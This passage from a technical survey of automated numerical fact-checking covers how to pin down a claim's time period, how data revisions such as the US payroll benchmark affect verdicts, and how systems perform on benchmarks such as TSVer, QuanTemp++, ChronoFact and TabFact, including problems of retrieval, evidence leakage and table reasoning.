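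The checker also has to read the data's definition, because a year or month in a table can stand for different things. A country's population "in 2020" may be a count for 1 July, whereas its emissions "in 2020" are a total for the whole year. US payroll figures for a month refer to the pay period that includes the 12th. Severe storms hit much of the United States in January 2026, mostly after that pay period, so the January job figures cannot show whether the storms reduced employment.

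### When the speaker gives no period

Many claims have no time expression at all. Suppose someone said "unemployment is falling" on 11 February 2026, when the US statistical office for employment published its figures for January. The rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) support opposite answers:

| Starting month | Rate then | Rate in January 2026 | Change in percentage points |
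|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4.4% | 4.3% | −0.1 |
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 4.3% | −0.2 |
| January 2025 | 4.0% | 4.3% | +0.3 |

The Bureau itself said that unemployment "changed little" in January, so a careful checker might not count the one-month drop as a fall either.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the same sentence about unemployment to illustrate a gap in the theory. They reviewed 121 works on the use of logic and other formal methods in fact-checking and concluded that "no accepted formalism exists for the temporal scope of a natural-language claim", meaning that researchers have not agreed on an exact way to write down which period a claim covers and which version of the data should decide it. Their search ran to the end of August 2026 and was not exhaustive.

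Professional fact-checkers work out the period by hand when they turn a loose statement into one they can check. Automated systems mostly skip this step, according to Kekatos and colleagues. Some rewrite a claim so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name, but this does not show which period the claim refers to.

One of their suggestions is to give the claim and the published figures to a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. For a claim that inflation fell by more than three points between two quarters, the solver would either find a reading that makes the claim true or prove that there is none. Such a proof would be valuable, but finding one favourable reading is much weaker evidence, because Johnson's 73% was also true of some period. A developer would have to limit the solver to periods that a listener could reasonably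 have taken the claim to refer to.

A checker can use default periods. For a claim about a current level, it can take the latest figure published by the date of the claim. For a claim about a government's record, it can start the period when that government took office. Some subjects have customary starting years. Strong and Vlachos (2025) note in *TSVer* that 1990 is a common baseline for climate claims, and that fact-checkers also refer to 2005 for the Kyoto Protocol and 2016 for the Paris Agreement.

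Any default will sometimes be wrong, so the verdict should state the period used. If another reasonable period would change the verdict, the reader should know that too. (A later section covers how to test whether a trend survives other start dates.)

### Choosing a version of the data

US payroll figures show how much a data revision can matter. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of jobs from a survey of employers. It revises each estimate twice over the next two months as more replies arrive. Once a year it also makes a benchmark revision, which corrects the series using unemployment insurance tax records that cover nearly all employers.

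On 9 September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) that it had probably overestimated the number of jobs in March 2025 by 911,000, or 0.6%. Over the previous ten years, revisions averaged 0.2% in size. The Bureau's early research suggested two main causes. Businesses had reported more jobs in the survey than in their tax records, and businesses that did not reply to the survey had fewer jobs in their tax records than those that did.

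A 0.6% revision to the total number of jobs can be a large revision to the change in jobs, which is what most political claims are about. According to Bloomberg's *US Payrolls Marked Down a Record 911,000 in Preliminary Estimate* (2025), the figures had shown nearly 1.8 million new jobs in the year to March 2025, or 149,000 a month. The revision removed 911,000 of these, about half of the growth, leaving about 880,000, or 73,000 a month.

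The Bureau did not change its official series until 11 February 2026. By then the revision to the March 2025 figure was 862,000, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) states, or 898,000 after seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly patterns such as holiday hiring. Both numbers are correct, so a checker has to know which one a claim uses. The update also changed these seasonally adjusted figures:

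| Figure | Last published before 11 February 2026 | Published on 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in March 2025 | 159,275,000 | 158,377,000 |
| Change in jobs in January 2025 | +111,000 | −48,000 |
| Change in jobs over 2025 | +584,000 | +181,000 |

Someone who said in mid-2025 that the US had gained jobs in January was repeating the official figures, but the claim is false according to the revised data. A checker should judge the speaker's accuracy against the data available on the date of the claim, and use the latest version to tell readers what really happened. A good verdict would give both answers, with the date of the data for each.

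Claims made between September 2025 and February 2026 are harder to check. The official tables still showed the old growth figures, although the Bureau had already announced that these were probably about 900,000 jobs too high. A checker that only downloaded the tables would have missed this warning, so checkers also need to read the statistical office's announcements.

Most revisions are smaller. The next preliminary revision, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), lowered the March 2026 estimate by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. The final revision is due in February 2027.

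A checker cannot recover an old version of the data from today's download, so it needs dated copies. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses COVID-19 figures from Our World in Data, a website that compiles statistics from official sources. It relies on a fixed archive from 19 August 2024 because the website can revise past values. Fact-checking software would need a series of such copies. Using only the latest one would also let in evidence published after the claim, which the next section discusses.

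### TSVer, a test of choosing data and periods

TSVer tests whether a system can find the right data, choose the right years and reach a verdict. Strong and Vlachos collected 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations, along with 400 yearly data series from Our World in Data. They started with about 6,000 claims and used HeidelTime to find those with time expressions and another tool to find those with numbers. When a claim had no date, they worked out the date from the fact-check.

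Each annotator then received a claim, the original fact-check and a set of possibly relevant series. They chose the relevant series, marked every range of years that would help to check the claim and explained each choice. Different annotators then saw the claim and the marked data, without the fact-check, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. They also wrote a justification, with help from calculated statistics and statements drafted by GPT-4o.

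Annotators gave the same verdict about 83% of the time, which is 0.77 on the agreement scale used for AVeriTeC. Strong and Vlachos report no agreement figure for the choice of years, so it is unclear how often two careful people would mark the same period.

In the test system, a language model first reads the titles, descriptions and units of the data series and lists those it needs. It then chooses the years and countries, and the software loads only that part of the data. This step is necessary because a series has about 11,000 records on average. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the series, the complete data came to less than a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for only 31% of claims. Finally, the same model gives a verdict and explains it.

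Strong and Vlachos score the choice of data by multiplying two numbers for each claim and averaging the results:

score = F1 for the choice of series × average overlap of the years

The overlap is the number of years in both the retrieved range and the annotators' range, divided by the number of years in either range. It is calculated only for the series that the system chose correctly.

Suppose a claim needs two series, and the system retrieves one of them and one irrelevant series. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. For the correct series, the annotators marked 1990–2020 (31 years), but the system retrieved 1990–2019 (30 years). Multiplying F1 by the overlap of 30/31 gives a score of 0.48, or 48 out of 100.

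The best system averaged 27.87. These are the results on the 280 claims used for testing:

| Model | Choice of series and years | Verdict accuracy | Verdict macro-F1 | Claims that failed because the data was too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.87 | 63.57% | 54.10 | 2.86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.83 | 62.86% | 52.63 | 4.64% |
| Mistral Large | 20.01 | 62.14% | 48.06 | 5.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.41 | 55.36% | 39.61 | 8.21% |
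| Ministral 3B | 11.32 | 49.29% | 38.60 | 16.79% |
| Ministral 8B | 11.03 | 54.29% | 42.31 | 8.57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.19 | 23.21% | 24.46 | 42.50% |

The top models got nearly the same number of verdicts right, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 178, GPT-5.2 at 176 and Mistral Large at 174. About 54% of the claims in TSVer are refuted, so the best accuracy is only about ten points higher than a program would get by always answering "refuted". The models' lead is larger on macro-F1, where the same program would score only about 17.5.

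The smaller models mostly retrieved far too many data series. Llama 3.1 8B chose 31,419, or about 112 per claim, compared with about 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra series lower the retrieval score even if the right ones are among them, which helps explain why Gemini scored under 28 on retrieval but still got most verdicts right.

The justifications were also weak. To score them, another language model split each one into separate facts and compared those facts with the ones in the human justification. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.36 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 46.51.

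Newer models have replaced both of these, but no later results on TSVer seem to have been published. The scores therefore reflect what models could do up to the end of 2025, and current systems may well do better.

### How one year can change the verdict

One of the claims in TSVer is from Johnson's 2021 speech to the United Nations, in which he said that the UK had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 44% in the last 30 years while expanding its economy by 78%. The BBC's *Boris Johnson at the UN fact-checked* gives the figures for two possible end years:

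| Period | Greenhouse gas emissions | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | −44% | +78% |
| 1990–2020 | −49% | +60% |

Both of Johnson's numbers are exactly right for 1990–2019. But figures for 2020, which included the effects of the pandemic, were already available. Compared with the figures for 1990–2020, he understated the cut in emissions and greatly overstated the growth. The BBC concluded that he was right about the general trends but that his figures were out of date.

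Simple date arithmetic would not have produced either period. Counting back 30 years from 2021 gives 1991–2021, but 2021 was not over, so it had no annual figure. The checker has to take into account that the latest complete year was 2020 and that emissions comparisons usually start from 1990.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose 1990 as the start year but ended the period in 2019, while the annotators had used 2020. Ending in 2019 made the evidence support the claim. It is unclear why Gemini chose that year, but any model given the claimed figures could pick the years that match them. It would be safer to determine the period before looking at the values.

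Ending the period a year early barely lowers TSVer's retrieval score. The overlap falls from 1 to 30/31, or about 3%, even though the error changes the conclusion. Choosing one wrong series out of two halves the score. The metric is useful for measuring whether a system finds roughly the right data, but a developer who cares about the end year needs to test that separately.

### Checking the order of events

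Some claims depend on the order of events. To check whether unemployment fell after a tax cut, software needs the date of the tax cut and the unemployment figures before and after it. Checking separately that taxes were cut and that unemployment fell is not enough, because unemployment could have fallen first.

*ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2025) describes a claim that Yossi Yona, an Israeli academic, studied for a PhD and became a professor before he joined the Left Camp of Israel party. He did all three, but he joined the party while he was still at university. An earlier system by the same researchers checked each event separately and accepted the claim.

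ChronoFact also compares the order. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts the events, and any dates attached to them, from the claim and the evidence.
2. It matches each event in the claim with events in the evidence by comparing their overall meaning, individual words and dates.
3. A classifier labels each event in the claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence.
4. A language model puts the most relevant events in chronological order, and a second classifier decides whether the claim's order agrees with the evidence.
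5. A final classifier combines these results into a verdict. Its training encourages it to accept a claim only if every event is supported and the order is right.

A full timeline also helps with events that overlap or happen more than once. The footballer Georgi Andonov played for Botev Plovdiv from 2002 to 2006 and returned in 2009. The earlier system used the dates of his first spell to reject a true claim about his return, whereas ChronoFact matched the claim to the second spell.

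To train and test the system, the researchers built ChronoClaims, a collection of 47,528 artificial claims. They took dated facts about a person or thing from Wikidata and had a GPT model turn them into sentences. They made the false claims by changing the order. Two people checked 500 of the claims, and each agreed with about 97% of the labels.

They also used two existing collections, T-FEVER and T-FEVEROUS, which contain the claims with time expressions from larger sets of artificial claims based on Wikipedia. T-FEVER mostly has claims about single events. T-FEVEROUS has more complex claims, but the events often have no chronological connection. A fourth collection, T-QuanTemp, contains the claims about time from QuanTemp, which real people made. The scores below are macro-F1:

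| Collection | Claims | GPT-4o | ChronoFact | ChronoFact without the order classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoClaims | 47,528 | 61.9 | 85.5 | 76.9 |
| T-FEVER | 25,066 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| T-FEVEROUS | 63,582 | 43.5 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| T-QuanTemp | 6,080 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 64.4 |

The low scores on T-FEVEROUS may be partly due to its uneven label distribution. Only 2% of its claims are labelled as having insufficient evidence, but that label counts for a third of macro-F1.

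Checking the order of events helped most on ChronoClaims, where the false claims put events in the wrong order. On the real claims in T-QuanTemp, removing the order classifier lowered ChronoFact's score by only 1.3 points. ChronoFact beat GPT-4o there by more than 12 points, so most of that lead must come from something else. The most likely cause is training, since ChronoFact was trained on each collection and GPT-4o received no examples.

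The researchers examined 50 of ChronoFact's mistakes on ChronoClaims. In 82% of them, the claim had no dates and gave the order of events only through words such as "thereafter" and "later". The other 18% involved events with several dates of differing precision, such as a politician's membership of a party "from 2009 until October 22, 2010".

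## Finding evidence on the web

Once the software has identified what a claim asserts and which period it covers, it needs a source for the true figure. Most systems search the web for one, but ordinary search methods handle numbers badly.

### Why search methods miss numbers

Keyword search, usually using the BM25 formula, ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well when the evidence repeats the claim's wording, but a page can state the same fact in different figures. If the claim is that Ohio has 7.2% unemployment, one page might say that 418,000 people were out of work in a labour force of 5.8 million, which gives 7.2% only after division. Another might round the rate to 7% or write "one worker in 14". Worse, a page that does contain "7.2%" may be about another year or state, and the matching digits raise its rank.

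Embedding search matches texts by meaning rather than exact wording. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A query about unemployment can therefore find a page about joblessness. But two sentences that differ only in a figure also get similar lists.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 artificial financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the right answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models averaged 62% on figures such as 0.8 but did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers, and they treated 8% and 0.08 differently.

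Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, explain part of the problem using ColBERT, an embedding method that compares texts word by word. For each word in the query, ColBERT finds the most similar word on the page, then adds up the similarities:

score = sum, over the words in the query, of the highest similarity to any word on the page

Suppose a query has ten words, one of them a number. A page with the wrong number but the other nine words might score 9 × 1 + 0.7 = 9.7. A page with the right number but different wording for four of the other words might score 6 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.4, so the page with the wrong number would rank higher.

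NumColBERT learns to give more weight to numbers that set a condition, such as the 500 in "smartphones under 500 dollars", and less to dates and model numbers. Fujimaki and Kato tested it on FinQuant, a set of 420 queries over 306,291 news sentences, introduced in *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (2024). Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant sentences appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 0.10, ColBERT trained on the same kind of queries scored 0.50, and NumColBERT scored 0.59.

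This is less useful for fact-checking, because FinQuant's queries retrieve sentences that meet a condition, and a fact-checker also needs evidence that contradicts the claim. A search that favours pages containing "7.2%" tends to find pages that repeat the claim. A query that names the measure, place and date but omits the value can find the official rate, whatever it is.

### How QuanTemp gathered its evidence

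QuanTemp, first called NumTemp, is the main collection for testing this kind of search. To build it, V and colleagues started with 278,636 fact-checks available through a Google tool in November 2023. They removed those not in English, which left 139,926, and picked out 15,514 numerical claims from the remainder. About a quarter of these claims came from PolitiFact.

V and colleagues then entered each claim into Google and kept the top ten results. They did the same with each question they generated about the claim. To keep out fact-checks, they discarded results from more than 150 fact-checking domains. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 423,320 snippets (short extracts from web pages) remained.

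Wikipedia supplied the most snippets, 28,124, followed by the New York Times with 8,430. Quora, a website where anyone can answer questions, supplied 4,967, more than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. No labour, budget or census agency is among the ten most common sources. The system also doesn't weigh sources by trustworthiness, so an answer on Quora can count as much as an official table.

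### Splitting a claim into questions

A search for a whole claim often finds pages about only one part of it. Claim decomposition splits the claim so the software can search for each part separately. V and colleagues compared two decomposition methods, both using GPT-3.5-Turbo. ClaimDecomp produces yes/no questions, and Program-FC produces a list of statements to verify, like the steps of a program.

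V and colleagues give the example of a claim that US discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, rose by more than 20% in two years without the stimulus and by more than 80% with it. When they searched with the claim itself, their classifier labelled it True. When they used questions from ClaimDecomp, such as whether discretionary spending had increased in the past two years and whether the increase excluded the stimulus, the label changed to Conflicting. With Program-FC it was True again, which they call an error caused by splitting the claim too finely. Program-FC made the opposite mistake with the tax claim from the first section, which it failed to split up.

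ClaimDecomp's first two questions mention neither percentage, so they don't favour pages that repeat the speaker's figures. But one of them refers to "the past two years", while the claim concerns the years around the 2009 stimulus. A search engine can't identify those years from the question, and a question that named them would probably have found better evidence.

To measure the effect on verdicts, V and colleagues gave the classifier three snippets per claim. These were either the top three for the claim or the top one for each of three questions. In a third test, the classifier read gold evidence instead. These are the macro-F1 scores from 2024:

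| Kind of claim | Search with the claim | Search with ClaimDecomp questions | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 49.55 | 53.34 | 60.87 |
| Temporal | 60.29 | 61.46 | 66.63 |
| Interval | 48.84 | 56.02 | 58.35 |
| Comparison | 40.72 | 53.59 | 60.74 |
| All | 52.48 | 57.12 | 62.85 |

The questions helped most with comparison claims, presumably because the two figures being compared are often on different pages. Overall, the questions closed a little under half of the gap between searching with the claim and having gold evidence. Program-FC, which scored 53.43, closed hardly any of it.

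Good questions can still turn up weak evidence, and a classifier can still reach the wrong verdict from good evidence. Two computer scientists rated ClaimDecomp's questions for 20 claims at 4.5 out of 5 for covering the whole claim, but rated the evidence only 3.2 for usefulness. The classifier scored only 62.85 even when given a professional's explanation of the answer, so better search could not have fixed all its mistakes.

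Decomposition may also matter less with newer judges. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested it on language models that reason through a claim several times before the system picks the best attempt. Adding yes/no questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions about side issues drew the reasoning away from the main point. The repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, so the questions added little.

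### Two kinds of leakage

A test of evidence search is fair only if the evidence was available when someone made the claim and does not contain the fact-checkers' answer. If the evidence includes the fact-check itself, the software only has to find the article and copy its verdict. Leakage also occurs when the evidence includes pages published after the claim, which a checker could not have found at the time.

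QuanTemp's list of blocked domains deals with the first kind but not the second. It also misses ordinary news sites that report on fact-checks. For instance, the headline of the Washington Examiner article about the tax claim reveals the Washington Post's verdict, though a date limit would exclude the article.

Pages published after a claim was made can also mislead a checker. V and colleagues illustrate their method with a claim that only 536 people in Georgia had signed up for Obamacare while 400,000 had lost their health insurance. The claim seems to date from 2013, when the Obamacare insurance marketplaces opened. One of the evidence snippets gives a figure of 846,000 sign-ups in Georgia, and another is about coverage lost in the "Medicaid unwinding", which began in 2023. A checker that compared 536 with 846,000 would reject the claim using a figure from a different decade.

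V and colleagues acknowledged that some later pages might contain a ready-made answer, and estimated that this affected a minority of cases. They also warned that the problem is hard to fix completely because many web pages have the wrong publication date.

### Searching as a fact-checker would

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) describes QuanTemp++, which keeps QuanTemp's claims but replaces the evidence. The researchers blocked the same fact-checking domains and added a "before:" filter to each search to return only pages dated before the claim. They filtered by date again when a system searched the finished collection, because a page gathered for one claim could be too recent for another.

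Venktesh and colleagues also changed the search queries. A fact-check shows indirectly what its author had to look up, so they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each claim with its fact-check and asked for up to ten short search phrases. One example in the instructions uses a claim that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by holding a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The fact-check explains that Howrah voted on 10 April, so the rally fell outside the 48-hour ban on campaigning. The example phrases include "election in Howrah 2021" and "locations of Howrah voting".

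After the researchers filtered out repetitive and irrelevant phrases, each claim had an average of 6.76 phrases left. The searches produced about 165,700 pieces of evidence. Three annotators reviewed 50 claims and judged 90% of the phrases relevant.

These phrases still hint at what to look for. Someone who sees only the claim about Modi might not think to look up when Howrah voted, but the verdict depends on that date. The evidence no longer includes the fact-checkers' answer, but their knowledge of the answer helped determine which evidence was selected.

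Nobody has a fact-check of a new claim, so this method cannot work outside a test. Venktesh and colleagues therefore trained Flan-T5-Large, a language model with 780 million parameters, to imitate the phrases from the claim alone. They then compared it with other ways of searching:

| Evidence given to the classifier | Possible for a new claim? | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | Yes | 50.67 |
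| Found by searching with the claim | Yes | 55.28 |
| Found with ClaimDecomp questions | Yes | 56.51 |
| Found with Program-FC statements | Yes | 56.57 |
| Found with the imitation model's phrases | Yes | 57.28 |
| Found with phrases based on the fact-check | No | 58.92 |
| Collected for that claim and supplied directly | No | 59.11 |
| Gold evidence | No | 62.85 |

The imitation model did slightly better than the two methods that used the much larger GPT-3.5-Turbo, but searching with its phrases found evidence no better than searching with the claim itself. Both scored 0.33 on the same 0-to-1 ranking measure as before, while the phrases based on the fact-check scored 0.57. The model probably learned what a good search phrase looks like without learning which fact would settle the claim.

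The 0.57 also makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The researchers counted a piece of evidence as relevant if they had collected it for that claim using the phrases based on the fact-check, so an equally good source found by a different query might not count.

### How much the wording gives away

In the first row of the table, a classifier that saw no evidence scored 50.67, while a program that always answers False would score 24.2. Collected evidence raised the classifier's score by 8.4 points, to 59.11, and gold evidence raised it by another 3.7. With collected evidence, the classifier scored about 35 points more than the always-False program, and it could get about three quarters of that improvement from the claim alone.

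The sentence "Ohio has 7.2% unemployment" doesn't show whether the figure is right, so the classifier is most likely relying on patterns in which claims fact-checkers choose and how people phrase them. For example, a viral post about a shocking death toll is usually false, while a politician's budget figure is often partly right. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled claims can learn to tell these apart without any data on deaths or budgets.

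The classifier may also remember facts from its original training on web text, but such general knowledge seems to be worth less than familiarity with the collection. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, which must know far more than such a small classifier, scored only 37.07 on QuanTemp++ without search. GPT-5.4 may have lost some points by answering "not enough information", a label that QuanTemp++ does not use.

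Such shortcuts would fail in many real uses. If a newsroom checked every figure in a speech, most of the claims would probably be true, unlike the ones fact-checkers select. If someone changed 7.2% to 2.7%, the wording would stay the same, so the classifier could easily give the same verdict. Researchers should report the classifier's score without evidence alongside the main result, because otherwise a score of 59.11 makes the classifier seem to use evidence much better than it does.

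### Agents that search repeatedly

The systems described so far write all their queries before seeing any results. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an agent, a language model that chooses its next action at each step, either giving a verdict or searching again. This should suit numerical claims, since the first page may show that the checker also needs a base figure or one from an earlier year.

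Wang and colleagues tested several agents on QuanTemp++. Each could make up to 30 tool calls per claim to search the web or open a page. The software blocked fact-checking sites, along with pages that had no date or were published after the claim. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| System | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.91 | 48.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.07 | 48.31 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | – | 50.75 |
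| MiroThink, 30 billion parameters | – | 62.63 |
| OpenFC after the first stage of training | – | 57.97 |
| OpenFC after both stages | – | 84.93 |

GPT-5.4 is not directly comparable because it used its own provider's search tool instead of the one with the blocks. Search clearly helped both models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without it. Qwen3-8B gained 15 points while averaging only 2.3 tool calls per claim across the study's six collections, so a little searching was evidently enough for most of that gain.

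OpenFC is Qwen3-8B with extra training, first on successful searches that GPT-5.1 had reviewed and corrected step by step. It was then trained on harder claims, with rewards for correct verdicts and for avoiding unnecessary tool calls. OpenFC scored 84.93, while the older classifier scored 62.85 even with gold evidence.

However, OpenFC was trained on claims from QuanTemp++, so it could have learned shortcuts, as the classifier could. The second stage of training raised its score by 27 points, but better searching is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Average tool calls fell from 9.9 to 9.1 per claim, and the share of new information in each result on QuanTemp++ rose only from 13.7% to 14.7%.

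OpenFC also improved less on collections it had not trained on. Compared with the original Qwen3-8B using the same search tools, it gained 37 points on QuanTemp++, 20 on health claims, 16 on recent claims about many subjects and 3 on climate claims. Some of its skill evidently carries over, but a good part of the 84.93 probably comes from training on QuanTemp++. Testing the trained model without search would help show how much, but the main results do not include this test.

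None of these comparisons shows whether repeated searching beats a single good search. Two other studies from 2026 address that question for claims in general. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), an agent modelled on FIRE raised accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a difference of only six claims, but lowered it from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 climate claims, a difference of two. Accuracy with gold evidence was 87.3% and 70.9%, so the agent was still missing a lot of useful evidence.

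Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. They first gave the software small collections to search, so that the evidence was easy to find. A single search combining keywords and embeddings found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Methods that searched repeatedly needed two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. On full-size collections, accuracy with the single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and repeated searches did not recover the loss.

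In the small collections, the single-search system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, although it had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these 33 cases, the model did not reach a definite verdict. In the other 18 it did, but the system's validation rules overturned the verdict. Numerical claims may benefit more from a second search because they often need figures from several sources, but neither study tested them separately.

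## Checking claims against a table

Once the software has the right table, a language model can check the claim either by reading the table as text and judging the claim directly, or by writing a short program to run on the table. The next section covers how to choose the right table from thousands.

### One claim, two methods

This invented table gives unemployment in six districts in 2024. Its caption adds that the numbers of people are in thousands.

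| District | Region | Unemployed | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | North | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Birch | North | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Cedar | North | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| All districts | North | 30.8 | 5.1 |
| Elm | South | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Fir | South | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| Hazel | South | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| All districts | South | 37.3 | 4.7 |

The claim is that more northern than southern districts had unemployment above 5%. A checker filters out the districts at or below 5%, counts the rest in each region and compares the counts. Alder and Birch remain in the north, and Elm and Fir remain in the south. The counts are equal, so the claim is false.

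The software has to flatten the table into a string of text before a language model can read it, usually with a vertical bar between cells and a line break between rows. The model then has to keep track of which column each number belongs to, and it may match a number to the wrong column or miscount. It may also take a shortcut and compare only the overall rates, 5.1% in the north and 4.7% in the south, which would lead it to accept the claim.

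With the other method, the model might write this Python program:

```
north = table[(table.Region == "North") & (table.Rate > 5)]
south = table[(table.Region == "South") & (table.Rate > 5)]
verdict = len(north) > len(south)
```

The program returns True, which is wrong. It filters, counts and compares correctly, but it treats the "All districts" rows as districts. Only the northern one of these rows is above 5%, so the program counts three districts above 5% in the north and two in the south. Anyone who knows Python can see how it got its answer, and an extra line that removes those rows first would fix the error.

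A program can also reach the right verdict by luck. If this one had used the "Unemployed" column instead of the rate, every row would have been above 5. The count would have been four to four, and the program would have correctly returned False. Researchers call this a spurious program, and a test that scores only the verdict cannot distinguish it from a correct one.

### Why real tables are harder

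Many published tables have headers that span several columns. If "2023" and "2024" each span a column for men and a column for women, a careless conversion produces two columns called "men" and two called "women", with no years. The software should combine the headers into names such as "2024, women" before a model or a program uses the table.

A table's units and scale often appear only in its caption. For example, if the caption gives unemployment in thousands of people, a value of 12.2 for Alder means 12,200 people. A program that receives the cells without the caption has no basis for multiplying by 1,000, so it would reject a true claim that Alder had about 12,000 unemployed people.

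Missing cells can cause unnoticed errors. Suppose the table had no totals and Elm's rate was missing. The south could then have one or two districts above 5%, so the claim could be true or false. But pandas, the usual Python library for tables, normally treats "missing > 5" as false, so the program would count one southern district and return True. A safer program would check for missing cells first and answer "not enough information" if filling them could change the verdict.

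Programs are better than direct reading for checking claims against long tables. A model that reads a table as text has to process every relevant row, which is impractical for data series as long as those in TSVer. The model may need only the headers and a few sample rows to write a program, because the program runs on the whole table.

### Four collections of claims about tables

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 118,275 claims about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, written by paid online workers. The workers first wrote true claims, then rewrote some of them to be false without simply adding "not". This removed most clues in the wording to whether a claim was true. A classifier that saw the claims without the tables got 50.5% right, about the same as guessing. In QuanTemp, a classifier could predict many verdicts correctly from the wording alone.

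TabFact avoids most of the difficulties described above. Chen and colleagues used only tables with fewer than 50 rows and 10 columns and no merged rows or columns. They also rejected claims with vague words such as "few" and did not normally give their models the captions. Even so, their best systems judged only about 65% of claims correctly, while the majority vote of five people was correct for 92.1% of a sample of about 2,000 claims.

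*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) made the task more realistic by combining tables with text. The evidence for its 87,026 claims can be sentences, table cells or both, from anywhere in Wikipedia. The dataset keeps complex headers and includes the nearest row and column headers with each cell. Annotators chose numerical reasoning as the main challenge for about 10% of the claims.

The first FEVEROUS system found complete evidence and gave the right verdict for only 18% of claims. Most failures came from the search, which found complete evidence for just 29% of claims. When Aly and colleagues supplied the right evidence, the classifier's F1 was 89 on supported claims and 87 on refuted ones, but only 34 on claims with too little evidence. They do not report a human score, but they found that annotators sometimes gave opposite verdicts because one had miscounted a large number of cells.

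*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,225 claims about tables from computer science papers. Some claims came from the papers, and a language model wrote false and unverifiable ones, which students then checked. In a sample of 100 claims, checking each one took 4.76 reasoning steps on average and as many as 11. An earlier contest, *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (2021), also used scientific tables, but its claims needed only one step.

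One claim in the SciTab collection compares a system's productivity score with random chance. A checker has to learn from the caption that "Prod." means productivity, find the score of 57.5%, know that chance is 50%, and subtract to get 7.5 points. The subtraction is easier than the steps before it. A trained annotator reached a macro-F1 of 84.7 on 60 claims, compared with 64.8 for GPT-4 on nearly the whole collection.

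*FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,400 claims that financial experts wrote about companies' quarterly and annual reports. These reports are long, and the relevant table is one of about 40. Some claims only need information from the report, while others need calculations or outside financial knowledge.

Two professional financial analysts and two computer science students each checked 60 FinDVer claims. The analysts averaged 93.3% and the students 86.7%, while GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, scored 76.2% on the main test. Failure to find the right passages explained only some of GPT-4o's errors. On the development claims, it scored 75.3% when software chose the passages and 83.0% when Zhao and colleagues supplied the right ones.

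The table below compares the four collections. The latest TabFact score comes from Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*. The latest SciTab score comes from *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026), which divides the checking among several language-model agents.

| Collection | Claims | Measure | People | Best first result | Latest result |
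|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | 118,275 | Accuracy | 92.1 | 65.3 | 91.2 |
| FEVEROUS | 87,026 | Right verdict with complete evidence | – | 18 | – |
| SciTab | 1,225 | Macro-F1 | 84.7 | 64.8 | 71 |
| FinDVer | 2,400 | Accuracy | 93.3 | 76.2 | – |

TabFact seems nearly solved, although GPT-4o's 91.2% accuracy was measured on 400 of the harder claims, so it is not directly comparable with the human score. On SciTab, software still trails people by about 14 points.

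### From logical forms to generated code

The first program-based system for TabFact had about 50 ready-made functions, such as "count", "average" and "greater than". It used words in the claim to choose plausible functions ("more" suggests "greater than"), tried many combinations of them on the table, and used a neural network to pick the most suitable program.

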